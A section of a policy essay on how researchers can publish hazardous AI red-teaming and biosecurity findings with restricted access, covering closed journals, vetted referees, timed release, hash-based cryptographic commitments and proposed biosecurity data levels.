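| Deposit with timed release | Yes | Only if someone adds it | Yes | After the date | Until the date |
| Cryptographic commitment | Yes | No | Hardly | No | Very good |
| Data levels | Not by themselves | No | If the dataset has a public record | On approval | Strict at the higher levels |

Governments have long run closed journals. The US National Security Agency started a classified technical journal for its staff in 1956, which gave contributors edited, dated papers that their colleagues could read and cite. The agency has since declassified many of the articles, so some contributors eventually had public papers as well.

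A government can run such a journal because it clears all the readers itself. AI hazard assessment has no common clearance, and testers sign NDAs with different companies, so several developers would have to agree on a list of readers. They might agree fairly easily on who could read biological detail, which has little commercial use to a rival, and much less easily on who could read about weaknesses in their own safeguards.

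DNA-screening specialists have made some progress with this problem. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 that maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. Flaws in screening software tend to affect several tools at once, so warning one maker isn't enough. The consortium has therefore drawn up data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice, and it is trying to set up a standing group of testers and toolmakers. Members of that group could serve as referees and readers for a closed journal.

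A paper that only 60 people can read can still gain a respectable number of citations for a specialised subject. If each reader has a 5% chance of citing it in a given year, it will gain about three citations a year. But most of those would be in the same closed journal, and the public databases that promotion committees consult would not count them. The journal could make these citations visible by publishing its table of contents and citation counts, provided that the titles revealed nothing hazardous.

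A closed conference would be quicker to organise, and testers would probably enjoy it more, since many have nobody to discuss the work with. But a talk in a room without phones gives a hiring committee very little to look at. In computer security, where conference papers count most, a restricted session with refereed papers and a public programme might fit existing habits quite well.

**Vetted referees with a public abstract.** An ordinary journal could send the full report to a few referees who had signed NDAs, then publish only an abstract, the authors' names and a statement of what the referees had checked. This would suit the postdoc who tested a new model with 40 troubleshooting questions. The abstract could include the two scores, the general method and the fact that one answer contained a hazardous tip that the developer now knows about.

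This contains the hazard better than a gate does, because only the referees and an editor see the full text. It also gives the author a dated, citable publication that a committee can find. But nobody can build on the restricted part, and readers have to trust two or three referees. If the referees' names are secret, readers can't judge whether they were competent. The journal could publish the names if the referees agree, or at least state their fields and confirm that they had no tie to the developer.

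Referees could also deal with exaggerated hazards by deciding, before they judge the science, which passages need protection. The journal would print the rest in full, so an author who wanted the prestige of a secret paper might end up with an ordinary one. The cleared referees who might write promotion letters would have a different job, assessing a whole candidate, but the same people could probably do both.

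A university library or similar body could hold the complete report and release it on a set date. The public record of the deposit would show who wrote the report and when, and other researchers could cite it before its release. Depositing the report would not get it reviewed, so the author would also need a journal or referees to do that.

The most important choice is whether a report is released or stays secret if nobody acts. If release requires someone's approval, a busy committee can keep the report secret for years by doing nothing. If release is automatic, a report that has become more dangerous may go online because everyone forgot about it. Automatic release seems right for old trade secrets and patched jailbreaks, but the yearly review suggested earlier is safer for hazardous biological details.

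A mathematical puzzle can enforce the release date instead of a librarian, but one such puzzle was solved much earlier than intended. In 1999 Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years of continuous computing. A Belgian programmer solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years of computing. Anyone who had used a similar puzzle to hide a dangerous protocol until 2034 would have misjudged the date by 15 years.

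### A cryptographic commitment, step by step

A scientist who can't arrange any of these can still prove when they had a result. The method is a more careful version of publishing a hash:

1. The scientist finishes the report and saves the exact file.
2. A computer generates a long random string, and the scientist adds it to the report.
3. The scientist runs the combined file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters.
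4. The scientist publishes those characters somewhere with a date that nobody can quietly change, such as a preprint server or a newspaper.
5. When it is safe, the scientist reveals the report and the random string. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

The random string stops people from guessing the report's contents. Suppose the postdoc's report were one sentence in a predictable form, such as "The model answered 26 of 40 questions correctly." Only 41 scores are possible, so a rival could write all 41 sentences, hash each one and see which matched. If the postdoc adds a random string of 256 binary digits, the rival must also guess the string, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

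A matching hash is very strong evidence that the exact file existed when the hash appeared, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. It doesn't show that the finding was original or who wrote the report, since a dishonest colleague could hash a stolen copy.

A scientist could also publish hashes of many predictions and reveal only the ones that came true. Someone who commits to 20 independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of being right, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right. A public register that numbered each person's commitments would let readers see how many were never revealed.

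Changing a single comma in the file changes the hash, so the scientist has to keep the original and the random string safe for years. Many NDAs require people to return or destroy confidential material when the work ends, which would leave the scientist with nothing to reveal. The contract could require the developer to keep the file and produce it on request. It should also explicitly allow publishing a hash, because a cautious lawyer might object even though the hash discloses nothing about the contents.

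A report that is only partly safe to release needs to be hashed in sections. If the scientist hashes a ten-section report as a single file, readers can't check nine sections against the hash, because the calculation needs all ten. Instead, the scientist can add a separate random string to each section, hash each section with its string, and publish a hash of the list of ten hashes. Later, the scientist can reveal nine sections with their strings, and only the hash of the tenth. Readers can then recalculate the nine hashes, put the tenth in its place in the list, and check that the list's hash matches the published one, without seeing the dangerous section.

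A commitment takes almost no effort and would have covered the 14 months before the Paraphrase preprint. But an unexplained 64-character string on a CV is unlikely to impress anyone. A commitment is most useful when added to a design that provides review and readers.

### Biosecurity levels for data

Several proposals from 2026 would sort biological data by hazard in advance, so that scientists wouldn't have to invent a scheme for each paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Bloomfield and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an AI model could learn from the data. They point out that two biological models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training.

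| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Only for people with accredited identities |
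| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in families likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Only after pre-screening, with the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment instead of downloading the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Researchers in England already analyse health records this way through OpenSAFELY. This arrangement contains a hazard much better than an agreement not to share copies. It suits large datasets, from which a reader needs only statistics. It would do less for a red-teaming transcript, because a reader could remember any dangerous tip in it.

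Bloomfield and colleagues describe complaints about the committees that control human genetic data for the US National Institutes of Health. These committees can take months to answer a request, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. To avoid these problems, Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme would guarantee a response time and allow appeals to a neutral body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Congress would pay for a shared secure platform so that small laboratories could comply.

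They also want objective rules, and they criticise American policy on dual-use research for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, but their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the levels are preliminary and expect the Board to replace the general wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until those lists exist, two reviewers could easily put the same dataset in different levels.

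It is also unsettled how much data such rules should cover. Yassif calls this a key open question, since controls might apply only to data linked to human pathogens or might have to extend much further. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data and lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. Lifting them is sensible for public health, but some data would then be open exactly when more people were interested in them.

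*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes applying access tiers to the tools themselves, partly because a developer who controls access to a tool can also oversee its use. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, wants Congress to fund a pilot scheme for managed access to data and the White House to create a single, standard data-use agreement. This would help academics, who might otherwise need their university's lawyers to read a new agreement for every dataset.

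Data levels alone wouldn't earn a scientist any credit, because a dataset would still need a public description, a review and a named author before anyone could cite it. The levels also don't cover chatbot transcripts or jailbreaks. Their main benefit for careers would be timing, because the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would check the decision by a deadline.

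Restrictions usually come much later. The National Academies' 2017 report on dual-use research says that publishing matters so much to a research career that there is a strong disincentive to impose limits at the publication stage. Its committee considered ways to manage dissemination at every stage from the first idea to the journal article, but didn't recommend any of them. Late restrictions are also less effective at containing information, because by the time a manuscript exists, its authors may have described the work to colleagues and presented early results at meetings. A postdoc who learns in the first month that access to half of the data will be restricted can plan a second, open paper or choose a different project.
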